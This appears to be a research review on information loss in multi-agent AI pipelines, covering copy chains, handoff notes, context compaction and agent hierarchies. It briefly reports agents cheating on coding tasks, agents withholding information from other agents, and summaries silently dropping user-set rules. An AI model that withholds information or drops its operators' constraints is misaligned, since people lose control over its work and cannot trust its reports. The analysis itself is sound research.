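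The claim would be wrong if a strong model told only to copy lost a large share of the facts. No result here shows that, but Zeng's test was easy, with messages that averaged fewer than 200 tokens and passed through six hops. In the editing experiments, GPT-5.4 did much worse on documents of 10,000 tokens than on those of 1,000. Copying may also become less reliable as documents get longer, but Zeng didn't vary the length of the briefs.

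The missing experiment would give the same briefs to strong and weak models under several instructions: copy everything, pass on the important parts, or complete one step of the task and report the result. It would then score the same facts after every hop. Zeng scored facts but always required a complete copy. Bu and colleagues varied what the sender had to keep, but they scored only the final answers and never had the first stage copy the problem word for word.

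Such an experiment would also show how the two causes combine. If a weak model loses 20 points by copying and a strong one loses 20 by selecting, a weak model that has to select might lose 40 points or far more. This matters because, as Zeng notes, developers are using small models in these intermediate positions to save money.

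## Handing over unfinished work: summaries written from summaries

In Bu and colleagues' pipelines, the first stage received the whole problem and could have passed all of it on. An agent that hands over unfinished work has a harder task, because it may not yet know which of its observations matter. Liu used invented game worlds with known rules to measure what such handoffs lose, so that each note could be compared with what it should have contained.

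### Worlds with hidden rules

Each of the 56 worlds is a small program. The agent reads a text screen, replies with one to five short actions and reads the next screen. Nobody tells it the goal. A row of five marks shows its progress, and its score for a life is the highest mark it reaches. A life ends when the agent reaches the goal, runs out of moves or triggers a rule that stops everything.

One world has two dials, two buttons and four lamps, with no on-screen explanation of the rules. The states of two lamps (off, dim, bright or blinking) show how to set the dials. The first button starts a timed operation and earns the first mark. The second completes the operation, but only if the dials match the lamps and the agent has made one further move beforehand. If three moves pass without a correct completion, everything stops. The agent wins after four completions.

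Each world has 16 versions with the same rules but different layouts, starting values and solutions. Successive lives use different versions, so the rules still apply for the next player, but a list of winning moves is almost useless.

Each world also has a designer's note that states all the rules in at most 300 characters. With this note, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the weakest model in the study, reached the goal in 95.8% of lives, compared with 0.6% without a note. Liu had dropped four of the sixty draft worlds for failing checks of this kind. In the remaining worlds, the rules fit in 300 characters, and a model given the rules can use them.

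Each world's rules break down into five to eight facts, such as the goal or what ends a life. A separate model, given only the note, used Liu's multiple-choice questions to grade each fact as right, wrong or absent. A second grader agreed with 91% of these judgements.

### Separating the causes of the loss

Liu compared four ways of playing eight lives, using the same versions of each world in the same order:

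- **Single agent.** One agent plays all eight lives and keeps its whole history.
- **Record chain.** A new agent plays each life after reading the full record of screens and actions from all earlier lives.
- **Re-grounded note chain.** A new agent plays each life with only a 300-character note to guide it, but the writer of that note could read the full record.
- **Plain note chain.** A new agent plays each life with only a 300-character note, which the previous agent wrote from the note it had inherited and its own life.

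Each arrangement differs from the next in one respect. If *M*, *F*, *C* and *R* are their average scores over lives five to eight, in the order listed, the total loss splits exactly into three parts:

*M* − *R* = (*M* − *F*) + (*F* − *C*) + (*C* − *R*)

The first part is the cost of changing the agent, and the second is the cost of compressing the record once. The third is the cost of repeated compression, in which each writer works from the previous note instead of the record. On the ten worlds where OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol lost most, the scores were 4.24, 4.29, 3.47 and 1.65:

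2.59 = −0.05 + 0.82 + 1.82

Repeated compression therefore caused 70% of the loss, and changing the agent caused none of it. The table breaks down the loss in the same way for three OpenAI models, each on the ten worlds where it did worst.

| Model | Change of agent | One compression | Repeated compression | Repeated compression as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | −0.49 | 0.72 | 1.08 | 82% |
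| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.05 | 0.82 | 1.82 | 70% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 40% |

Astra's 82% is high partly because its fresh agents did better than the agent that had played every life, which makes the total loss smaller. When the comparison is with the record chain instead, repeated compression accounts for 60% of Astra's loss, 69% of Sol's and 47% of Terra's. Terra gained least from giving the writer the record, and Liu suggests that a weaker model is also worse at summarising a full record.

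Choosing the worlds with the largest losses also tends to exaggerate the effect, because some plain chains will have done badly there by chance. Sol's results on all 56 worlds avoid this problem. Its average score was 3.77 in the plain chain, 4.16 in the re-grounded chain and 4.41 as a single agent, so access to the record recovered about 61% of the loss. The ten worst worlds accounted for nearly three-quarters of Sol's total loss, so most worlds had little to recover.

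### Eight generations for about four lives

All six models scored lower in a plain note chain than as a single agent.

| Model | Plain note chain | Single agent | Loss | Single agent's lives needed to match the chain's eighth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.12 | 4.57 | 0.44 | 4.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.77 | 4.41 | 0.64 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.40 | 3.07 | 0.67 | 3.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.94 | 2.52 | 0.59 | 2.5 |
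| GPT-6 Luna | 1.87 | 2.13 | 0.26 | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (31 worlds) | 1.79 | 2.22 | 0.43 | 3.0 |

For four of the models, a chain of eight generations did about as well as a single agent with four lives. The chains were still learning, since their scores kept rising on average until the last life. Between 19% and 48% of what a single agent gained from experience did not reach later agents in the chain.

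Stronger and weaker models lose information in different worlds. Sol lost 0.03 marks in worlds it could solve alone within two lives, 0.62 in those that took three or four, and 1.01 in those that took longer or that it never solved. The weaker models lost relatively little in some of the worlds where Sol lost most, because they had learned little there even with their full history. A team that upgrades its model might therefore see handoffs improve on its old tasks but run into the same problem on harder ones.

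### Why missing facts stay missing

If a fact was right in one of Sol's notes, it was right in the next note 89% of the time (87% for Astra). A fact missing from one note appeared in the next only 14% of the time (15% for Astra). Wrong facts were rare, but the next note was about three times as likely to repeat them as to correct them.

These rates go a long way toward explaining why the notes stopped improving. If *x* is the share of facts that are right in one note, and wrong facts behave like missing ones, the share in the next is about

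0.89*x* + 0.14(1 − *x*)

Sol's first notes had 30% of the facts right. The formula predicts that this share will rise to 48% by the fifth note and eventually level off at 56%. The actual share reached 50% by the fifth note and stayed there, although the designer's notes fit every fact into the same space.

Liu describes the chains as good at carrying a conclusion, but they lose 11% of the facts at each handoff. If the losses were independent, only 44% of the facts in a first note would survive seven more handoffs without being rediscovered. The larger problem is that few missing facts get added, because many rules take several lives to work out.

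Suppose that in the world with the dials, one agent succeeds with a dial at 2 while a lamp is dim. It might conclude that the dial always belongs at 2 and write that down. In the next life, the lamp is bright and the dial has to be at 3. The note didn't mention that the lamp had been dim, so the second agent sees only that the advice was wrong. If it could compare the two lives, it would suspect that the lamp indicates the setting.

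Better instructions can't restore an observation that the writer never saw. On Sol's ten worst worlds, asking the writer to revise the inherited note instead of writing a new one raised the score only from 1.65 to 1.98. Asking for a ledger of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open gave 1.57. Longer notes helped far more. With a limit of 1,500 characters, the plain chain scored 3.83, presumably because the notes had room for observations whose meaning wasn't yet clear. Raising the limit to 3,000 brought no further gain. When the writer could read the full record, 300 characters were enough to score 3.47, and 1,500 did no better.

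"Repeated compression" therefore covers two kinds of loss. A chain can lose a fact that was already in a note, as any series of summaries can, or it can lose the raw observations needed to work out a new fact. The second kind seems to matter more here, because most of the facts missing from the plain chains were rules that nobody had written down. When Sol's writers had the record, they were twice as likely to add a missing fact, and late notes had 47% of the facts right instead of 24% in the worlds that Liu graded under both conditions. A chain that only has to preserve facts it was given may lose much less through repetition.

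The worlds are small and synthetic, and the models come from only two providers, so the size of the loss may not carry over to real work. Liu recommends storing the raw record outside the agent's working context and giving it to whoever writes the next summary, but this may also be harder to do in real work. The record of eight short games fits in a model's context, whereas many systems summarise because the record has become too long. A writer that had to read such a record in pieces might need intermediate summaries, which could bring back some of the loss.

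### People passing on what they learned

Liu modelled the design on an experiment by Tessler, Madeano and colleagues (2021), *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations*. Ten chains of eight people each played ten unfamiliar video games in the style of early Atari titles. Every player had two lives per game, then wrote a message for the next player. The text box already contained the message they had received, which they could edit. Their pay depended partly on how well the next player did.

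Later players completed more levels with fewer key presses. The typical message grew from two sentences to six over the eight generations, and about 80% of the editing consisted of additions. A player who did badly often left the useful parts of the message in place, so the next player could recover quickly.

Tessler and colleagues compared the chains with people who had played alone with unlimited lives. In most games, the average chain reached the same highest level as the average individual, in roughly the same number of lives. They also report a correlation of 0.87 between the areas under the learning curves of chains and individuals across games. This correlation is weaker evidence that the chains kept up, because it mainly shows that the same games were hard for both. It would be perfect even if chains always did half as well as individuals.

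The human chains therefore did much better, relative to individuals, than Liu's model chains. This doesn't show that people are better at handing over unfinished work, because nobody has yet tested people in Liu's worlds and the human design had several advantages. People weren't limited to 300 characters, they had two lives to understand a game before writing, and each new player faced the same levels as the last, so advice about a particular route remained useful. They could also edit the message, but Liu's test of revised notes copied that advantage and recovered little.

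### Notes that agents keep rewriting

Some agents keep a file of lessons and update it after every task, which creates a chain of summaries even if the same agent does every task. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested this with puzzles in which a model has to infer how one coloured grid turns into another. GPT-5.4 solved all 19 puzzles in one set without notes, then wrote lessons from the correct solutions to those same puzzles. It still solved every puzzle when it wrote the lessons from all the solutions at once, but when it updated them after each puzzle, its accuracy fell to 52.6% by the tenth round.

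The choice of puzzles makes the notes look more harmful than they were. GPT-5.4 did not solve the same puzzles on every attempt, so a set chosen because it had solved every puzzle would probably have produced some failures on later attempts even without notes. This affects the comparison with having no notes, but not the comparison between writing lessons all at once and updating them repeatedly. In ten repeated runs on a wider set of 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without notes, it solved an average of 58.5% without notes, 55.1% after one round of note-taking and 38.5% after ten. Most of the drop in average accuracy therefore came after the first round.

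Zhang and colleagues also changed what the model could do when it updated its notes, while giving it the same puzzles in the same order.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing notes freely | 43.2% |
| Only add notes, with old ones visible | 50.0% |
| Add and delete notes, but not edit them | 64.0% |
| Only add notes, with old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the raw records instead of notes | 76.6% |

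With the old notes hidden, the model wrote each new note directly from fresh evidence. A single compression therefore lowered the score by 6.6 points, and building on old notes lowered it by another 26.8. Liu's results for the stronger models show a similar split. The influence of old notes on new ones seems to have done at least as much harm as rewriting existing notes, which Zhang and colleagues call the most damaging step. In their tests, forbidding rewriting alone recovered only 6.8 points, while also hiding the old notes recovered another 20.

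A single rewrite can also destroy almost everything. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, call this "context collapse". In their example from AppWorld, a test in which agents carry out tasks in simulated apps, a model rewrote all its notes at every step. After 60 steps, the notes were 18,282 tokens long and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent had scored with no notes.

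This single case doesn't show how often collapse happens, but it does show why assuming a steady average loss per rewrite could be misleading. The same was true in Laban and colleagues' editing experiments, where a few severe failures caused most of the damage. As a remedy, *Agentic Context Engineering* proposes storing notes as separate items. The model suggests small additions, and ordinary software merges them into the collection, so no single step rewrites everything.

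That may prevent sudden collapse but not slower decline. *Useful Memories Become Faulty* tested this method and six others, and each eventually fell below its best score in at least one setting. Some decline is expected by chance, however, because the best score is the highest of several noisy scores.

### Rules lost through repeated compaction

Context compaction replaces a coding agent's overlong history with a summary. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tracked three rules through this process. The agents had to rebuild existing programs, and the rules barred them from copying the original, using the internet, or basing their code on the original implementation. The rules appeared only in the first message, but the prompt for each summary asked the model to keep any constraints that should persist.

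On average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing after the first compaction, 1.93 by the tenth and 2.65 by the thirtieth. Once a summary had dropped a rule, nothing in the later history stated it again. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51. The later averages come only from runs with many compactions, and more of those runs may be by the models that omitted most, so repeated compaction may explain less of the rise than it seems to.

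The agents could still finish their work because they could reread their code from disk. For the two models with the largest context limits, compacting earlier and more often made little difference to task scores. Someone who looked only at those scores wouldn't notice that the rules had disappeared. Salle and colleagues found no evidence that the missing rules caused cheating, since the cheating they saw had begun before the first compaction.

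In *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), Salle and colleagues report that only about 17% of user instructions about how an agent should carry out a task survived a single summary. An experiment on repeated compaction therefore has to measure how much of the loss comes after the first summary, and two such experiments give different answers.

| Experiment | Before compaction | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 |
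|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty project constraints | 100% | 91% | 62% | 46% |
| Details from long coding conversations | 90.1% | 43.2% | – | 36.8% |

The first row comes from *Facts as First-Class Objects* (Zahn and Chana, 2026), which placed the constraints in an 88-turn conversation about a software project. Most of the loss came in the second and third rounds. But total compression also rose, from 9-fold to 17-fold and then 31-fold, so a single summary as short as the last one might have lost just as much. Zahn and Chana were also promoting their own way of storing facts outside the conversation.

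The second row comes from *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues, 2026). They shortened each conversation to a sixth of its length, added about 60,000 tokens of new work, and tested recall. They repeated this cycle three times. The first cycle caused 46.9 of the 53.3 points lost. It may have removed most of the fragile details, leaving little for later summaries to lose. The new material also made the old facts harder to find, and the model answering the questions had only 7 billion parameters, so it may have missed some facts that were still in the summary.

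A smaller test in *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) had a model with 1.5 billion parameters read a document containing twelve facts and summarise its memory at intervals. It recalled between 33% and 56% of the facts, and did worst when it summarised most often. When it could retrieve the original passages instead, recall stayed near 95%. Some of the gap between the two methods comes from summarising even once, so only the drop in recall with more frequent summarising suggests that repetition causes further loss.

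Keeping the original may not help if the agent has to decide to look at it. Salle and colleagues saved the full history to a file before each compaction and told the agent where to find it. This didn't reliably improve task scores, and on a test of replicating research papers, GPT-5.3-Codex's average score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. Liu's method instead gave the record directly to the model that wrote the next note.

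*Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) addresses a different error, in which a summary includes the model's own plan and the agent later can't distinguish it from an established fact. Before the agent sees the summary, a judge model compares each entry with evidence from the history and removes those without support. The next compaction starts from the pruned version, which can keep unsupported claims out of later summaries. However, pruning can't restore a rule that the summary has already left out.

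## Deep agent hierarchies: reports from built systems and what the chain results predict

In an agent hierarchy, managing agents divide a task among subordinates, who may divide it again. Each subordinate reports its results to the agent above it. Nobody appears to have run a retelling experiment on a hierarchy several levels deep. The nearest evidence comes from developers who have built teams of agents, researchers who have studied failed runs, and experiments on summarising long documents in stages.

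### What developers report

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that plans research, starts three to five subagents to search in parallel, and combines their findings. In early versions, the lead gave short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent then investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. The lead's original instruction was too vague, so the failure did not come from distortion along a chain. In response, Anthropic had the lead give each subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits to its task.

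Anthropic recommends that subagents save some kinds of work to files and send the lead agent only a short reference, to minimise what it calls a "game of telephone" as results travel up. The method suits code, reports and charts, which the lead would otherwise have to rewrite. At the end, a separate agent receives the source documents and the finished report, and finds the passages that support the report's claims. This can expose claims that have no source, but an agent that starts from the report is unlikely to notice findings that the report left out.

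Anthropic doesn't give figures for how much information these measures saved. Its team of agents outperformed a single agent by 90.2% on an internal test, but teams use far more tokens. On a separate test of web research, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in scores. The gain is therefore weak evidence of how much information the subagents' reports lost.

The largest team in these accounts had only one layer of management. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes how one lead and 999 helpers reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. The agents used a shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and log finished work. They submitted their proofs to a common repository, where a grader checked them using Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step. The lead didn't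 have to rely on a helper's word that a proof was complete, and one helper could build on another's theorem without hearing about it from the lead.

Anthropic's first attempts at this proof, with a smaller team, had failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project. Anthropic succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, describes as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs. According to Anthropic, each statement also had a description in ordinary language so that agents could search for and reuse it. A bad description could send an agent to the wrong theorem, but the agent could still read the exact statement.

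These accounts show that very large teams can succeed when agents share exact records, but not how much the records contributed. Prove2Me also changed how the agents divided the work and compiled their files. The 1,000-agent run used a newer model and started with 47 lemmas from the earlier proof. Most work also has no equivalent of Lean, so a manager of market researchers, for example, has to judge their reports some other way.

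Other accounts from Anthropic suggest that delegation has limits. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they treat one another as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, but struggle as peers without a clear hierarchy. *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese summary of that research, says that groups whose members each held part of the relevant information chose the best option at most about 85% of the time, less often than a single agent with all the information could. Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) adds that in several companies, a single agent with access to specialised instructions often produced better work than a design with subagents. Losing less information through fewer handoffs may be one reason, but the single agents also had different prompts and tools.

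Leaving out some detail is also a purpose of delegating. Garg (2026), in *The Orchestrator's Tax*, argues from one incident in a coding project that a subagent is valuable mainly because it keeps material out of the manager's context. A subagent that reads forty files and reports only the one relevant line has done its job well. A fair measure of distortion in a hierarchy would therefore count only the details that the manager needed.

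### What studies of failed runs can show

Failure studies cover many more systems. Cemri and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,642 records of agent runs from seven frameworks and identified 14 types of failure. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) lists the three groups of failure as system design, misalignment between agents (poor coordination), and verification of the result. *LumiMAS* (2025) lists types of misalignment that include withholding information from another agent, ignoring another agent's contribution, and drifting off the task. Zeng cites research of this kind as attributing over a third of failures to misalignment, so distorted or missing messages, which are only part of that group, must account for a smaller share.

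The labels are also hard to interpret. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) used a model to apply the same 14 labels to conversations between small models. The labeling model marked information withholding in about 18.5% of them and some failure of specification or system design in about 88%. When most conversations contain at least one fault and many contain several, it is hard to tell which one decided the outcome.

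Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, examined 3,211 failed runs in which agents exchanged messages over several rounds. The agents mainly had trouble correcting errors and reaching a joint decision, and many of these problems appeared only after they had seen one another's answers. In some runs, the group suppressed a correct answer that only a minority held. Because the collection contains only failed runs, it can't show how often groups in general suppress a correct minority or rightly overrule a mistaken one.

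*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case closer to a reporting chain. In a sequential pipeline, later agents committed to a confident probability without checking whether the earlier agents had found any substantial evidence. The case shows how a weak finding can become a firm conclusion, but one case is not enough to estimate how often this happens.

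*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled comparison in which agents that shared a directory of files solved as many unfamiliar puzzles as four times as many agents working independently. This shows the value of sharing findings, but the teams had no managers, so it doesn't measure what is lost when findings pass through one. A controlled comparison could measure that loss by giving the same team the same tasks twice, once with managers who read summaries and once with managers who read the original reports.

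### Merging summaries of summaries

The upward half of a hierarchy closely resembles hierarchical merging, a common way of summarising very long texts. A model splits a text of, say, 100,000 tokens into sections, summarises each one, and then merges groups of summaries until one is left. A fact from the third chapter of a novel may go through several rewrites, as a worker's finding does on its way to the top.

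Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, warn that repeatedly merging summaries can amplify made-up statements. They tested three ways of adding source context: replacing the intermediate summaries with relevant source passages, refining the summaries with those passages as evidence, and using citations to tie the summaries to the source. On legal documents and stories, with Llama 3.1 models, adding source context consistently gave better results than plain merging. Refinement tended to work best when the passages came from extractive summarisation, which selects sentences from the source instead of rewording them.

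This is good evidence that re-grounding helps in a tree as well as in a single chain. Forecasting how errors grow with depth would also require an error rate for each level of merging, which doesn't seem to be available for current models.

Merging summaries can also cause an error that a single chain can't produce. Suppose one section is accurately summarized as "the manager resigned" and another as "the manager was arrested." If the sections were about different managers, a model given only the summaries may treat them as one person who resigned and was arrested.

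A tree of summaries can be useful if the reader can go back down to its more detailed levels. *SPD-RAG* (2026) describes an earlier system, RAPTOR, which builds such a tree and retrieves text from whichever level suits the question. This raised accuracy on a reading test by 20 percentage points. *SPD-RAG* itself assigns one subagent to each document and repeatedly merges their findings, using Ou and Lapata's approach of replacing intermediate summaries with source passages.

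### How many hops a hierarchy needs

A hierarchy of 1,000 workers in which every manager reads ten reports and writes one has 100 team managers, ten division managers and one top manager, who reports to a person. After a worker writes a report, managers retell its contents three times, once at each level. In general, *N* workers with *b* subordinates per manager need log *N* / log *b* retellings, so a million workers with ten subordinates per manager would need only six.

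The losses in the first few hops therefore matter more than what remains after a hundred. If each element of a given kind has the same chance of surviving every hop, its half-life gives the share that should arrive:

| Half-life in hops | Elements in the library story | Left after 3 hops | Left after 6 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hedges and claims | 12.5% | 1.6% |
| 3 | The longest-lived of the percentages, quotations and duration | 50% | 25% |
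| 7 | The shortest-lived of the dates, vote and names of people | 74% | 55% |
| 57 | The longest-lived of those | 96% | 93% |

If managers are told to share "the important parts", as in Ghafouri and Ferrara's experiment, a person at the top of such a hierarchy should usually learn what happened and who was involved, but seldom how certain the worker was. The prediction about certainty is based on only two hedging phrases in one story from that experiment. It would be wrong if hedges reached the top of a three-level hierarchy about as often as names did under the same instruction. A different instruction should give a very different result, since Zeng's strong model lost almost nothing over six hops when told to copy.

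### Compression at every level

Managers can't copy everything if reports have to stay short. When each manager's report is as long as one of the ten it received, the top manager reads a hundredth of the workers' text, and the reader of the final report sees a thousandth. The library story shrank only to about a quarter of its length over a hundred hops, so far less detail has to be cut in a single chain.

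Removing the middle managers wouldn't change the overall compression, because 1,000 reports would still be condensed into one. It would reduce three rewrites to one and let a single manager compare all the reports directly. But if each report were 500 tokens long, that manager would have to read 500,000 tokens, more than the 200,000-token limit of Anthropic's lead agent in 2025.

Suppose each report has room for ten findings and no two workers report the same thing. The workers have 10,000 findings between them, and at most ten can reach the final report. If those are the ten that matter most, the hierarchy has worked perfectly. The quality of a deep hierarchy therefore depends heavily on whether managers can recognise an important finding among a hundred, three times in a row. Single chains don't test this skill.

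Merging should also favour findings that several workers share, because ten mentions of the same delay take up no more space in the merged report than one. A researcher could test this by planting a finding in one of ten reports, then planting another of the same length and importance in five of the ten. If both survived equally often, repetition wouldn't be an advantage.

Managers can still copy a small part of each report word for word. If 1% of the workers each marked a 30-word warning for copying, the ten warnings would take up 300 words of the final report. If 20% did, the warnings would take up 6,000 words, and the managers would have to start selecting again. When few warnings are marked, a strong model should pass on nearly all of them. If warnings were often lost even though there was room for them, that would show that copying becomes less reliable when a manager also has to merge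 ten reports, a combination Zeng didn't test.

### Instructions on the way down

Instructions branch as they go down, so one manager's mistake can affect many workers. Suppose each manager writes one brief for all ten subordinates and has a 5% chance of leaving out a restriction, such as "do not contact customers". After three hops, an average of 0.95³, or about 86%, of workers would still have the restriction over many runs. The other 14% would be clustered, because a team manager's omission affects ten workers and a division manager's affects 100. In 5% of runs, the top manager would leave the restriction out and none of the 1,000 workers would receive it.

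Workers under the same manager should therefore tend to make the same mistakes. If their mistakes were no more alike than those of workers under different managers, the cause would more likely be individual misreading than the managers' briefs.

Better reporting wouldn't reveal distortion in the briefs passed down, since a worker with the wrong brief can give an accurate answer to the wrong question. But this distortion should be easier to prevent than losses on the way up. There is only one original request, usually short, and the system can attach it to every brief. The same fix wouldn't work for reports, because sending all 1,000 originals to the top would defeat the purpose of having managers.

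### Handoffs over time

Three levels of management can involve many more than three rewrites, because a manager on a long job may have to summarise its own history after reading a worker's report and before writing one itself. If each of the three managers did this once, a finding would go through six rewrites, and the expected survival of a hedge would fall from 12.5% to 1.6%. Ten such summaries per manager would make 33 rewrites, by which point the library story had lost most of its elements. The long chains in the experiments are therefore more relevant to a hierarchy that runs for weeks than to one that answers a single question.

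This calculation assumes that the worker's report exists only in the manager's working history. A manager that can reread the report from a file before writing avoids the extra hops. Liu describes an experiment in which KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted coding agents and gave the task to a successor. Notes from the first agent reduced the successor's work but had a smaller effect on whether it solved the task, perhaps because the code was still available.

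A researcher could test the prediction by comparing two hierarchies of the same depth, one whose managers never summarise their history and one whose managers often do. If the final reports were equally complete, counting levels of management would be enough to predict information loss.

### What parallel branches can correct

Several workers can sometimes correct one another's errors. Suppose *n* workers estimate the same cost. Each estimate has an independent random error with standard deviation *σ*, and all of them share a bias *b*. The typical error of their average is

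√(*b*² + *σ*²/*n*)

If the random error is £10,000 and every worker tends to guess £5,000 too low, a single estimate has a typical error of about £11,200. Averaging ten estimates reduces it to £5,900. Averaging a thousand reduces it only to £5,000, because the shared bias remains.

Agents that run on the same model are likely to share biases. 冷眸 reports that such agents behaved similarly in Anthropic's experiments, including on key decisions. If they all tend to make cautious claims sound more certain, adding more of them won't restore the caution. Mixing models should help only to the extent that their biases differ, and most of the models Belem and colleagues tested raised certainty more often than they lowered it. If the average bias shrank steadily as identical agents joined the team, that would mean the errors were mostly random.

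In many hierarchies, managers give each worker a different part of the work, so there are no overlapping reports to average. Only one worker may be able to notice a particular problem.

### Opening the original files

A manager who opens a worker's file reads the original finding rather than a retelling, however deep the hierarchy is. If every manager wrote from the relevant files, the losses should depend much less on the number of levels. If accuracy still fell steadily with depth, the cause would be the managers' reading or selection rather than the chain.

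It is hard to know which files are relevant. A link beside a claim lets the reader check that claim, but a finding that a manager left out has no link. Random checks can find omissions, but they will probably miss a problem that few workers recorded. A person who opened 20 of the 1,000 worker files at random would have a 2% chance of seeing a problem that only one worker had recorded, and a 46% chance if 30 workers had recorded it.

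### A warning on its way to the top

Consider a worker testing a payment system who reports: "In one of three test runs, a refund over £500 may have gone out twice. I couldn't reproduce it." Suppose each manager has an 80% chance of mentioning the problem, and a 50% chance of keeping the doubt if it does. The second figure corresponds to a half-life of one hop, while the first is only an illustration. If nobody restores what an earlier manager dropped, these are the chances of each outcome:

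| Report by | Warning with its doubt | Warning without its doubt | No warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team manager | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Division manager | 16% | 48% | 36% |
| Top manager | 6% | 45% | 49% |

If managers selected better, so that each mentioned the problem 95% of the time, the final report would include the warning in 86% of cases, but would include both the warning and the doubt about it in only 11% of cases.

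The final report might refer to "duplicate refunds over £500". Details like the sum tend to survive retelling, while "one of three test runs" and the worker's identity are more easily lost. Without them, a reader couldn't tell a single unexplained event from a thousand confirmed ones and wouldn't know whom to ask. The wording would most likely be moderately confident, since chains in Ghafouri and Ferrara's experiment settled at that level of confidence. That could delay a launch unnecessarily, but if the warning were lost, a real fault could reach customers.

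If each manager had to copy the warning word for word and did so 99% of the time, it would arrive complete in 97% of cases. A link to the test records would also let the reader see what happened. Planting similar warnings in a working hierarchy would be a simple test of the forecast. If managers were told only to share the important parts and most warnings still reached the top with their caveats intact, a half-life of one hop would be far too short an estimate for warnings.

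Now suppose that 30 of the 1,000 workers each see one duplicate refund, and that each manager, because nobody can reproduce the problem, mentions it only if at least two subordinates report it. If the 30 workers were spread at random, only about three of the 100 teams would contain two or more of them. If the division managers and the top manager applied the same rule, the problem would reach the final report only about 4% of the time. A single query to a shared log would find all 30 reports.
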